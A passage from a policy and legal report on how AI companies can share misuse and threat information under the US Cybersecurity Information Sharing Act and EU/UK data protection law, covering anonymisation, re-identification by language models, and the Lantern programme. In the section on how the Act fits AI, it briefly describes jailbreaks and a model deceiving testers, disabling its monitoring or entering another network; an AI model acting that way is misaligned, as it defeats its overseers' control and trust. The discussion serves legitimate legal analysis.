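The recovery in 2024 also came from one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and passed on data from its customers. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal collection. That is about 4.4 million indicators in each, so the total of 10.3 million probably counts the same indicators twice. Contributions from everyone else grew from 1.1 million in 2023 to roughly 1.5 million, far less than the tenfold rise in the total.

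Even an accurate count of indicators wouldn't measure how useful the service is, because one indicator might expose a whole espionage campaign while another lists an internet address that the attacker abandons the next day. Participants told CISA that filtering and sorting troubled them more than volume, because they couldn't easily pick out the indicators relevant to their own industry. CISA has since added a score showing its confidence in each indicator. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied, all private organisations. Those they interviewed found the service useful, although organisations that found it useless would probably have left already.

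AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or more than $110,000 a year for each participant in 2024. Other organisations may benefit indirectly, since an ISAC that takes part can pass the data to its members.

The Act's protections were the same in 2022 as in 2020, yet sharing fell by 93%. Legal protection may be necessary for some companies, but it isn't enough to keep them sharing. An AI channel will have few members and is likely to depend on one or two of them even more heavily than the cybersecurity channel did. Its managers should track how much of the useful material each member supplies, and quickly find out why if a major contributor stops sharing.

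### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and since that ended it has passed only short extensions:

- **September 30, 2025.** The Act expired as the government shut down.
- **November 12, 2025.** The law that reopened the government revived the Act until January 30, 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025).
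- **January 30, 2026.** The Act lapsed again, this time for a few days.
- **February 3, 2026.** President Trump signed an extension to September 30. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that it applied retroactively from the original expiry date.
- **September 2026.** A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to December 11, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.

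The Act was still in force on December 8, 2026, three days before that deadline. That day, the House introduced a bipartisan bill that would fund the government until March 19, 2027, and also extend the Act (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Neither chamber had passed the bill.

Most of Congress seems to support a longer renewal. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Paul would support renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is mainly about the *agency* called CISA, which communicated with platforms about posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Act is also known as CISA, and Gary Peters, the committee's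 senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the two. Paul's concern doesn't depend on that confusion, but the Act is an odd place to address it because it governs how threat data is shared, not whether posts are removed.

Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the Act until 2035. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that only the House version included one. Renewal may become more likely in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul loses the chair. Maggie Hassan, whom Matishak expects to replace him, co-sponsored one of Peters's bills.

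### Did companies stop sharing?

Supporters of renewal predicted that a lapse would do great damage. CNAS quotes a legislative staffer's forecast of "maybe an 80 to 90 percent reduction" in the flow of threat information.

The actual effect seems to have been much milder. Data Protection Report found that sharing continued during the 2025 lapse, although companies had to reassess the risks. In October 2026 Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" without a long-term extension. In March, Daniel and two co-writers had argued in the CNAS article that sharing would decline sharply without the Act's protections. His later comment is more persuasive because it weakens his own case for renewal.

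It is still one person's impression, and it concerns the whole period of short extensions more than the weeks when the Act was not in force. Members of an established alliance already have contracts with each other, so they needed the statute less. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, which wouldn't show up among existing members. Daniel also noticed fewer alerts from CISA, but attributed this to cuts in staff and funding. Monthly AIS figures from the autumn of 2025 would be better evidence, but the published audits stop at the end of 2024.

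Even after a lapse, the Act protects sharing that took place while it was in force, and the February extension retroactively covered the earlier gaps. But a lawyer advising a company in October 2025 could not have known that Congress would do this, so anyone deciding then whether to send account details had to assume the protection might never return.

Members of an AI channel can use their own agreement to prepare for the next time the Act lapses. They can promise each other confidentiality and limits on how shared information is used, and agree to send only notices without personal data during a lapse. They can also keep using the Act's definitions, which Congress has moved to a part of homeland security law that doesn't expire with it. However, a contract can't bind a regulator or stop a user from suing, so it replaces only some of the lost protection.

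### ANCHOR-CI and conversations outside the Act

The Act protects indicators and defensive measures, but people planning for a major attack need to discuss many other things. They might ask which hospitals could manage for a week without their records system, or which supplier all the hospitals depend on. Until 2025 they could discuss such questions in the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), where government officials met industry representatives.

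Homeland Security dismantled CIPAC and, 15 months later, replaced it with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). According to Health-ISAC, CIPAC's protections gave executives the confidence to discuss incidents as a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure, and the new charter omits those protections.

A participant in ANCHOR-CI can still send an indicator through the Homeland Security process and rely on the Act's protection. The Act may not protect a company that admits in a meeting that it ignored an alert for three weeks, because much of that admission would describe the company's management rather than a threat. AI companies that join such meetings should keep to general lessons and send specific technical findings separately.

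### How well the Act fits AI

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI, and CNAS found that Homeland Security's November 2025 guidance doesn't mention it either. Companies therefore have to apply definitions written for computer networks to models that can also cause harm through the information they give people. Four kinds of information show what the definitions probably cover.

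The Act covers a jailbreak if it threatens a computer system. It clearly covers the flaws that the American testing center found in ChatGPT Agent, because an attacker could have used them to take control of the agent. It probably also covers a jailbreak that makes a model write code for breaking into a hospital's computers, as an attribute of the attack on the hospital. It is harder to tell whether the Act covers a jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen. This jailbreak defeats a safeguard, but the Act defines a security control as something that protects a system and its information, and this safeguard protects the public. A company could argue that the jailbreak damages the model's integrity by making it do what its developer forbade. An opponent would reply that the user only violated the terms of service, and that the Act excludes such violations.

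**Theft of model weights** fits the Act best, because weights are information stored on a computer and copying them without permission is an attack on their confidentiality. The company can share how the thieves got in, the addresses they used and a description of what they took. It could not use the Act to share the weights themselves, because nobody needs them to recognise the attack.

It is less clear whether the Act covers distillation, or copying a model through its answers. As with the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, coverage is most doubtful when the copier is a paying customer. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but that the Act would "absolutely" benefit from new definitions for distillation. CNAS wants Congress to protect the sharing of signs of distillation, such as unusual query patterns and coordinated extraction.

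The Act probably doesn't cover a biological-risk evaluation. A finding that a model gives useful help with a pathogen describes a danger to people, not an attack on a computer system. The Act mentions weapons of mass destruction only in its list of purposes for which the government may use an indicator it has received, and that doesn't make a biology test an indicator. If the testers got their result by breaking into the developer's systems or hijacking an agent, the company could share that method as an indicator, but not the score.

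**Signs of deception in a model** may or may not count as indicators under the Act. Suppose a model gives false answers in a test because it has worked out that honest ones would delay its release. This is an important warning, but no one has made an unauthorised effort to harm a system. The case is different if the model disables its monitoring software or gets into another organisation's network, as Claude models did in the incidents Anthropic reported. The Act refers to an "action" without requiring a human to take it, so a description of how the model got in is probably an indicator. A model that only seems able to hide its activity from a monitor falls between these cases. The Act defines a vulnerability as any attribute of software that could help to defeat a security control, which arguably includes an ability to evade monitors.

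The Act is therefore least helpful for the dangers that most distinguish AI from other software. Tests of a model's biological knowledge rarely contain personal data, so the lack of protection against privacy lawsuits may not matter much. The missing protections from regulators, publication and antitrust claims matter more, because a company might have to reveal that its own model is dangerous.

An incident report often mixes material the Act covers with material it doesn't. If a company sends CISA one document that describes a jailbreak, the biological test in which staff found it and the manager who delayed the response, the Act protects only the parts that meet its definition. The company is safer if it puts the indicator in a separate document, labels it, removes unrelated personal details and sends it through the Homeland Security process. It can then decide whether to send the rest,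 on the assumption that the Act doesn't protect it.

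## Removing personal data before anything is sent

The 2015 Act requires a company to remove only personal details it knows are unrelated to a threat, and it gives no guidance on notices that fall outside the Act or go to Europe. A company that wants to share more widely needs a stricter routine for removing personal data, and it has to finish this before sending anything because it can't reliably recall a notice that recipients have copied.

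### The order of work

In the hospital case, the company could proceed as follows:

1. **Ask what the recipient needs.** The program's maker needs the version, the faulty function and a way to reproduce the flaw, but has no use for the users' details. This step comes first because nobody has to edit what the company leaves out.
2. **Replace the conversation.** Staff describe what the user tried and how the model responded. If the recipient has to reproduce the behaviour, an engineer writes a new test prompt, with invented code that contains the same kind of flaw, and checks that it has the same effect.
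3. **Remove identifiers.** These include names, e-mail and IP addresses, handles and payment details. They also turn up in file names and in comments that programmers leave in their code.
4. **Coarsen rare details.** A named town becomes a country, and an exact date becomes a month or a season.
5. **Test for re-identification.** Someone who did not edit the notice tries to work out whom it describes, using web searches and several language models.
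6. **Record what was removed.** The company lists the kinds of detail it took out or changed, such as "employer, town, dates", and tells the recipient, who might otherwise treat an altered date as a clue. The list should not repeat the details themselves, or it becomes another copy of the personal data.

Replacing the conversation with a rewritten version usually protects people most, but some jailbreaks depend on exact wording and may fail when rewritten. In those cases, the company has to keep the sentences the jailbreak needs to work and cut the rest.

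### When a record counts as personal data in Europe

Under the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the controller or someone else is "reasonably likely" to use to identify them, so a theoretical possibility of identification is not enough. Relevant factors include the cost and time identification would take and the available technology.

The EU Court of Justice applied this test to IP addresses in its 2016 *Breyer* ruling. German government websites had logged visitors' IP addresses, which changed from one connection to the next. Only the visitors' internet providers knew who had used which address. The Court ruled that the addresses were personal data for the website operator if it had a legal way to obtain the provider's information, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack. They would not be personal data if identifying the visitor was illegal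 or took disproportionate time, money and effort. An AI company that logs the IP address of a suspected attacker is in much the same position as the website operator.

The Court returned to the question in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with random codes that only the Board could link back to them, according to the privacy blog datenschutz notizen, and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the Board should have told people it was sharing their comments with Deloitte.

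Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the Court held that the comments were about their authors because they expressed personal opinions. But coded comments are personal data for the recipient only if that recipient can reasonably identify the authors. The duty to inform people of who will receive their data depends on whether the sender can identify them when it collects the data. The Board could identify everyone at that point, so the duty applied even if Deloitte could not. The case concerned the EU institutions' own data protection law, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data in identical words.

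Suppose the company in the hospital case replaces each user's name with a code and keeps the key. The records remain personal data for the company. They may not be personal data for a university laboratory that receives only the codes and a technical summary, but they probably are for another AI company that can recognise the same prompts in its own logs. The company therefore has to consider each recipient separately. A recipient may also forward the records to someone who can identify the users. The company's privacy notice should mention such recipients from the start, because it would be hard to add them on the day the company finds an attack.

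The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would have written a version of this recipient-by-recipient test into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of national authorities, and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it went beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

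Governments in the Council of the EU seem to have agreed. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed a Council draft that dropped the new definition. The draft also dropped a proposed power for the Commission to set rules on pseudonymised data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the Council's latest text, dated May 21, still left out the definition and that the GDPR amendments were still before the Council. Companies have to work with the old definition until a new law is in force.

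The *SRB* ruling applies with or without the Omnibus, which makes the deletion less important. In the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a collection of governments' comments, France supported keeping the present definition as the Court's most recent rulings interpret it.

### Names are the easy part

Suppose one of the flagged users had written: "I'm on nights on the IT desk at St Anne's in Harwick, and we've been running the old records program since the flood." The message contains no personal name, and software can easily delete the hospital's name, but the job, the town and the flood remain. Anyone who searches for the flood will probably find the hospital, and people who work there may know who was on duty.

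Until recently, few people would have taken the trouble to identify someone from text with the names removed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how far language models have changed this. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person from what remained. It correctly named 226 of them (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per attempt.

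People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to stay anonymous, so a careful user would be harder to identify. Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. They believe the agent identified nine of the scientists, but they couldn't confirm every match.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, then told 15 set-ups of various models to identify the person behind each interview. The five best succeeded 47–48% of the time. Three models identified 15–28% of the people without web search, using only what they had learned in training, so keeping a notice on a computer with no internet access isn't a complete defence.

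Wen and Li then tried several ways of protecting 143 interviews, each of which at least one set-up had identified. Twelve set-ups identified the original versions 75% of the time on average. Automatically masking names, places and similar terms only reduced this to 62%, and 85% of the interviews were still identified by at least one set-up. The masking software looks for fixed categories of words, but the clue is often an ordinary phrase that gives a role, a project and how long it lasted.

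Replacing true details with false ones reduced the average success rate in identifying people to 34%. Even then, at least one set-up identified 99 of the 143 people, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details are also a poor choice for sharing risk information, because a recipient might waste days investigating them.

Removing more detail protects people better but leaves less for the recipient to use. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured both effects on 53 real interviews whose subjects an AI agent had previously identified. Three different models then attacked each cleaned version:

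| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Useful detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic masking of names and similar terms | 26–40 | 96% |
| One request to a model, with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One request to a model, with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA first uses a model with web search to look for details that could identify the particular person described, as well as standard ones such as age and occupation. It masks those passages, generates several replacements, and picks the version that reveals least. Differential privacy adds a controlled amount of randomness, here by swapping words, which gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy. At the strictest setting, it protected everyone but left no information for the reader in the text.

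The detailed instructions did worse than the minimal ones, probably because they also told the model what to preserve. A company that simply asks a chatbot to anonymise a log may therefore get readable text that protects hardly anyone. "Useful detail" here means facts a social researcher would want. A security engineer needs different facts, so AURA might keep more or less of what matters in an incident report.

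The results also depend heavily on which model tries to identify people. After automatic masking, one model identified 26 people and another identified 40. A company that tested its notice with only the weaker model would underestimate the risk. It should test with several models and avoid sending raw details to an outside search engine, because that would disclose them. A notice that passes may still fail against next year's models, which is a good reason to limit how long recipients keep it.

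These experiments also matter for the legal test in *Breyer*, under which data can fall outside the definition of personal data if identifying someone from it would take disproportionate effort. A search that costs a few dollars is hard to call disproportionate. The researchers mostly studied people with a substantial public record, so a student with no online presence may be harder to identify, but the company usually doesn't know which users have such a record.

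### How ordinary details single someone out

A detail can look harmless because thousands of people share it. Suppose the AI company has two million users in a country, and a draft notice describes one of them as a hospital IT worker in a named county who works nights and started the job this year. With invented but plausible proportions, the group shrinks quickly:

| Detail added | Share of the remaining users who match | Users left |
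|---|---|---|
| Has an account in the country | All | 2,000,000 |
| Works in hospital IT | 1 in 500 | 4,000 |
| Works in the named county | 1 in 40 | 100 |
| Works nights | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Started the job this year | 1 in 5 | 2 |

If the company removes the county and the starting date, the description fits about 400 people (4,000 ÷ 10). The recipient still learns that the user works nights in hospital IT, which may be all it needs to judge whether the user was an insider.

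The arithmetic is only a rough guide. New staff may be more likely to work nights, in which case more than two people would match. The company also rarely knows its users' jobs, so it has to estimate the proportions from outside figures, such as the number of hospitals in the county.

The recipient's knowledge matters more than the number of people who fit the description. A hospital manager who reads the notice knows who works nights, and may need only one of these details to identify the employee. The manager could also cause harm without identifying the right person, since both of the remaining employees could come under suspicion. European law sets no minimum group size that makes a description safe. A channel can set its own minimum, but should raise it when the recipient knows the people concerned.

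### Hashed e-mail addresses

Companies that want to compare users without exchanging readable e-mail addresses often hash the addresses. A hash function turns each address into a string of characters that looks random. Nobody can run the function backwards, but the same address always produces the same string.

Hashing is useful because the same address always produces the same hash, but this also means hashed addresses are not anonymous. If a company sends a rival the hashed addresses of flagged users, the rival can hash its own customers' addresses and identify anyone who appears on both lists. A recipient without customers could do the same with a list of addresses from a data breach.

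FTC staff warned companies in July 2024 not to treat hashed data as anonymous, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024). They singled out cases in which the recipient can undo the hashing, and gave the online therapy service BetterHelp as an example. The FTC had accused the company of sending hashed email addresses to Facebook, which could match them to its own users.

Hashing is still worth doing. A rival learns little about flagged users who aren't its customers, and members can add a secret key to the calculation so that an outsider who steals the list can't test addresses against it. But members with the key can find matches, so they should treat the list as personal data.

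### Lantern and the risks of sharing identifiers

Lantern is the closest working example of companies sharing account details about suspected wrongdoers. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies against online child sexual abuse, launched it in 2023. A company that finds abuse on its platform can upload a "signal", such as a web address, the hash of a known image, a keyword or an account name. Other members check whether it leads to abuse on their own platforms. Governments and police can't join.

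Before the launch, the coalition commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) noted that signals could include names, birth dates and contact details, and identified several risks that would also apply to an AI channel:

- **Repeated errors.** If one company wrongly flags a user, several others may close that person's accounts. The user then has to appeal to each company separately.
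- **Lost context.** A recipient can't see the conversation in which a suspicious phrase appeared and may misread it. Sending more of the conversation would help, but it would also expose more personal communications.
- **Scope creep.** Members define vague offences such as grooming differently, so they may share signals that have little to do with child abuse. BSR warned that prejudice could put LGBTQIA+ people and sex workers at particular risk of false accusations.
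- **Government access.** A shared database may attract official demands for data, even if no government is a member.

BSR also found that sharing user data might conflict with some companies' privacy policies and that some legal teams had advised against joining. BSR predicted what might go wrong but did not measure how often it happened. The coalition replied that it had implemented nine of BSR's 19 recommendations and was pursuing or investigating the other ten.

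Several of Lantern's current rules address these risks. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, staff must review a signal manually before uploading it, and the recipient must find a violation of its own policies before acting. When the suspected offender is a child, the sender shares the signal only with the company directly concerned. Members deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, and the coalition kept only each signal's type and removal date.

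These are sensible rules for an AI channel to copy, but it is hard to tell how well they work. Lantern's main performance measures count the accounts, web addresses and pieces of content that members acted against, but not the accounts closed by mistake or the successful appeals, which would show whether BSR's main fear had come true. The ban on government members isn't a complete barrier either. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* disclosed that three companies told the coalition in 2024 that they had received requests for information related to Lantern.

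### What investigators lose

Lantern also illustrates how much investigators can do with identifiers. In one case, Meta shared signals about a network of people who appeared to be selling child abuse material. The payments company Block used those signals to find 18 connected accounts on its Cash App service. According to the coalition, the transactions would otherwise have been difficult to link to abuse. A general description of how such networks operate would be unlikely to have led Block to those accounts.

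Account details made up 6,941 of the 983,602 signals that members shared in 2025, or 0.7%. The coalition wants to reverse a decline in these signals, because a recipient is more likely to find a match when it has several pieces of information about the same offender. Members acted against 31,504 accounts in 2025, down from 102,082 in 2024. The shortage of account details may have contributed, but the coalition cautions that the totals also depend on how companies record their results.

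Coarsening data can also make it less useful to investigators. Early results that the Tech Coalition reported for 2024 suggest that the payment companies in Lantern could investigate more effectively when a signal included the date and amount of a confirmed transaction. If a sender had changed "$45 on March 14" to "a small payment in spring", the companies could not have found the payment.

An AI company can avoid some of this loss by sharing in two stages. It first sends a notice without personal data, marked with a reference number, and keeps the original in a restricted store. If a recipient finds similar activity, it asks for a particular identifier and explains why it needs it. The company checks whether it has a legal ground to disclose that identifier and, if so, sends only that. In the hospital case, another AI company might need one e-mail address to confirm a match, but not the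 prompts or the payment card.

This has drawbacks. The original remains personal data that could be stolen, so the company needs a date for deleting it, perhaps based on how quickly attackers abandon their accounts. The recipient may also fail to recognise similar activity from the description alone, and so never ask for more detail. Answering a request also takes time, perhaps an hour if someone is on duty but two days over a weekend. When attackers are already inside a hospital's systems, waiting could do more harm than disclosing an address, so the company should decide in advance which identifiers it may lawfully send in an emergency and who can approve it.

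## Sharing personal data under European Union and British law

To settle in advance which identifiers it may send, a company has to answer six questions under European and British law:

1. Who is the controller of the data?
2. Which legal ground covers the disclosure?
3. Is the disclosure compatible with the purpose for which the company collected the data?
4. Do the data reveal anything sensitive, such as someone's health, or a suspected crime?
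5. Does the company have to tell the user?
6. Does it have to assess the effect on people first?

The answers can differ by recipient. In the hospital case, suppose the company's Irish subsidiary runs the flagged accounts and is considering sending details of the two accounts that share a payment card to the police, a rival AI company or a government AI body.

### Who controls the data

The subsidiary is the controller of its consumer accounts, so it can decide for itself whether to send prompts from them to the police. When it holds a corporate customer's prompts only on the customer's behalf, the GDPR requires it to follow the customer's documented instructions, which are unlikely to include sending prompts to the police. If it sends them anyway, it becomes the controller for that disclosure and has to justify it. The company can reduce this problem by stating in its contracts that it monitors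 corporate accounts for serious misuse on its own responsibility.

Companies that exchange single records are usually separate controllers of their own copies. Members of a shared database of suspicious accounts are joint controllers if they decide together what goes into it and what they use it for. They must then agree who informs users and who answers their requests, but a user can exercise their data protection rights against any of them.

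### The six legal grounds

The GDPR doesn't rank its legal grounds, but most of them fit voluntary disclosure badly:

| Ground | When it could cover a voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|
| Consent | Rarely, because asking would warn an attacker |
| Contract with the user | Hardly ever, because the company can supply its model without giving the user's details to others |
| Legal obligation | Never for a purely voluntary disclosure, only for what a law or binding request requires |
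| Vital interests | When someone's life is in danger and no other ground clearly applies |
| Public task | Only if the law gives the task to the company |
| Legitimate interests | Often, if the company can pass a three-part test |

If the attackers had shut down an intensive care unit, the company might be able to rely on vital interests to share the internet address they were using. That ground is too narrow for ordinary warnings, so a sharing channel will mostly depend on legitimate interests.

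The main guidance on the legitimate interests ground is the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2024*, adopted in final form on November 10, 2026. The Board warns companies not to treat this ground as a "last resort", but also not to choose it automatically because it seems less restrictive.

A company may need more than one legal ground to share data about a single incident. In its October 2024 draft of the guidelines, the EDPB described a company whose customers' data leak in a cyberattack. The company must notify the data protection authority, so legal obligation covers the personal data in that notice. It may also want to give the attackers' IP addresses and online identifiers to the police and the cybersecurity authority. If no law requires this, it can rely on legitimate interests, provided each disclosure passes the test.

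### The three-part test in the hospital case

The company must have a legitimate interest and need to use the personal data to pursue it, and the user's interests and rights must not outweigh that interest. The company must assess all three conditions and write down its reasons before it sends anything.

A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real when the data is shared. The company may rely on its own interest in stopping people from using its model to attack hospitals, or on the hospitals' interest in keeping their systems running. "Preventing misuse" would be too vague. Matheson's *EDPB publish OSS case digest on legitimate interest under the GDPR*, a law firm's summary of regulators' decisions, reports several cases in which a company lost its legal ground and breached its duty to inform people because it had described its interest too vaguely.

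Recital 49 of the GDPR helps with this part of the test by recognising network and information security as a legitimate interest, as long as the use of data is strictly necessary and proportionate. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, and they guide how courts read the binding articles. The examples in Recital 49, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, include preventing unauthorised access to networks and stopping the spread of malicious code.

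The recital lists public authorities, emergency response teams, network operators and security providers, and an AI company may be none of these. The company could probably still claim an interest in network security, since the Court of Justice accepted in *Breyer* that an ordinary website operator could have an interest in keeping its site working. A firmer limit is that the recital covers only network security. That includes an attempt to break into a hospital's computers, but a user who asks for help growing a pathogen threatens people directly, so a company that wants to warn others about that user has to argue from public safety instead.

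**Necessity.** The company must ask whether it could protect the hospitals just as effectively in a way that intrudes less on the users. The answer depends on what each recipient can do with the data:

| Recipient | What it needs | Does it need to know who the users are? |
|---|---|---|
| The program's maker | The version, the faulty function and a way to reproduce the flaw | No |
| A government AI body | The technique and how the model responded | Usually not, because it tests models |
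| A rival AI company | A way to recognise the same users | Perhaps one e-mail address, hashed if possible |
| The police | Evidence of who is planning the attack | Yes, if the prompts point to a crime |

Most disclosures of identifiers would fail at this stage, before anyone has to weigh the hospitals' safety against the users' privacy.

The company then weighs the benefit of the disclosure against its likely effect on the users. It considers what kind of data it would send, what could happen to the users, what they could reasonably expect, and what safeguards would limit the harm.

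If the prompts only ask for flaws in the program, and one of the e-mail addresses belongs to a security firm, the users may well be testers. A warning could lead them to lose their accounts with several AI companies or bring them to the attention of the police, so the company should not share their identities. If the users instead paste in a draft ransom note and a list of hospitals, the danger to patients is much greater and an innocent explanation is much less likely. The company then has a good case for sending the account details to the police, and a weaker but plausible case for sending one address to a rival that promises to check its own evidence before acting.

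The EDPB draft supports this emphasis on evidence. In discussing fraud, the Board thought a company's interest in reporting someone to the police might prevail only if its data were accurate and demonstrably relevant. It also wanted the fraud to be of substantial importance. The Board expects particular care with children, whose interests should generally prevail over a company's. A company therefore needs a stronger reason to name users it suspects are school students.

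The final guidelines seem somewhat more favourable to companies. In the draft, the Board gave companies no credit in the balancing test for respecting users' GDPR rights, since the law already required it. Wery (2026), a Belgian lawyer, writes in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* that the final version counts both the positive effects of using the data and the safeguards that the GDPR already imposes. The final version also discourages regulators from replacing a company's reasonable assessment with their own, although Wery thinks it remains unclear how far they must defer. A careful written assessment therefore helps a company more than it did under the draft, but a regulator may still disagree with it.

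### Reporting a possible crime

Recital 50 treats telling a competent authority about possible criminal acts or threats to public security as a legitimate interest, whether in individual cases or in several cases involving the same acts or threats.

The Court of Justice was stricter in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a 2023 ruling in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. It held that a commercial company can't, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting and sharing personal data to help the police prevent, detect and prosecute crimes, because that objective is unrelated to its business. A company can still share the data if a law requires it to.

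In its draft, the EDPB reconciled the ruling with the recital by distinguishing systematic collection from occasional reports. A company may not collect data in a general, preventive way to supply the police, but it may consider reporting a crime it happens to discover. The final guidelines have a section with the same title, and a company should follow the final wording if it differs from the draft.

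AI companies fall between these two cases because they monitor conversations systematically. If a company monitors to protect its service and enforce its rules, the discovery of a planned attack is arguably still incidental. That argument is much weaker if the company adds a filter because the police asked for one, or forwards every flagged account automatically. An automated feed like the one CISA runs for threat indicators would therefore be a poor way to share account details in Europe. Staff should review each case and decide whether to report it.

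Recital 50 also does little to support sharing with two of the three recipients in the hospital case. A rival is not an authority, and a government AI body may not be a *competent* one, since a mandate to test models doesn't obviously include investigating hackers. The police or the national cybersecurity authority would be safer choices. The AI company would still be in a weaker position than the company in the Board's example, because it is reporting an attack on someone else, although nothing in the recital limits its use to reports by victims.

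### The original purpose, sensitive data and suspicion

A company may want to use an e-mail address in a warning when the user gave it only to open an account. The GDPR allows a new purpose if it is compatible with the original one, which depends on the link between the purposes, the context, the kind of data, the consequences for the person and the safeguards. The EDPB interprets recital 50 to mean that a report to the police can often be compatible. Disclosure to a rival is harder to justify this way. The company has a stronger case if its privacy notice has told users from the start that it uses account data to detect serious misuse and may warn other AI companies.

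The GDPR prohibits companies from using special categories of data, which include information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions, so a company can't rely on them alone. It needs both an ordinary legal ground and an exception, as Europrivacy notes in a summary of the Board's guidance on web scraping.

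Any patient records that users pasted into their prompts are health data, so the company should remove them from anything it sends.

Under Article 10 of the GDPR, a private company may handle data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. The article doesn't settle whether an unproven suspicion counts, and countries differ. The company can lower the risk by sending facts, such as the prompt and the time, without calling the user a hacker. This may not be enough, because listing an address in a channel for reporting attackers amounts to an accusation. A company that plans to name suspects to its rivals should check the national law in each country where it does so.

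### Telling users and assessing the impact

The privacy notice has to state which legitimate interests the company relies on and the kinds of recipients of the data. The EDPB adds that users should be able to ask for information about the balancing test, and that a notice alone doesn't prove that people expected the disclosure.

The company may not want to tell a suspected attacker about a specific warning. If its notice already covers the purpose and the kinds of recipients, it usually doesn't need to send an individual message. If the notice doesn't cover them, the GDPR gives the company that collected the data no general exception for avoiding a tip-off, though national law may provide one. The GDPR does excuse a rival that receives the address from informing the user if that would seriously impair the purpose.

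The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people who ask who received their data are generally entitled to the recipients' actual names. Users can also object to the disclosure, and the company must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the user's interests. The Board treats this as a stricter test than the original balance. If a user in the hospital case objects and produces a testing contract with the hospital, the objection would probably succeed. When the company erases or corrects the data, the GDPR also requires it to tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, so it needs a list of everyone who received the data.

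An impact assessment is a written study of how a use of personal data could harm people and how the company will reduce the risk. The GDPR requires one before any use that is likely to create a high risk. A channel that compares user accounts across companies, and may get people banned from several services, probably needs one. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which concern the EU's Digital Services Act, similarly describe an assessment as likely to be mandatory when a very large online platform identifies systemic risks.

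One data protection impact assessment can cover a set of similar disclosures, so the members of a sharing channel should complete it before the channel opens. A good assessment is hard to write during an emergency, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. If the assessment shows a high risk that the members can't reduce, they have to consult the data protection authority before sharing the data, which can take several months.

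### What a public body needs

The recipient of personal data needs its own legal ground for using it, and public bodies can't rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their tasks. Under the GDPR, lawmakers decide what personal data an authority may use. Otherwise, an authority could expand its own powers by deciding that its interests outweighed those of the people whose data it wanted to use.

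A government AI body therefore needs a task with a basis in law. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a government department, and British law recognises a department's functions as a possible basis for a public task. The institute must still show that it needs the data for those functions, which would be hard if it wanted the names of people whose jailbreak it was testing.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it has to follow different legislation, Regulation 2018/1725, which governs how EU institutions use personal data. According to its recitals, lawmakers wanted the rules to match those for national public bodies as far as possible. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the regulation, which has no legitimate interests ground. The Office would usually rely instead on a task that the AI Act gives it, such as supervising providers of general-purpose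 models.

The GDPR still applies when the company shares data with the Office. Before sending account details, the company should ask the Office which task requires them. If the Office can't name one, it probably has no ground for receiving them, and the company will struggle to argue that the disclosure was necessary.

### Britain's recognised legitimate interests

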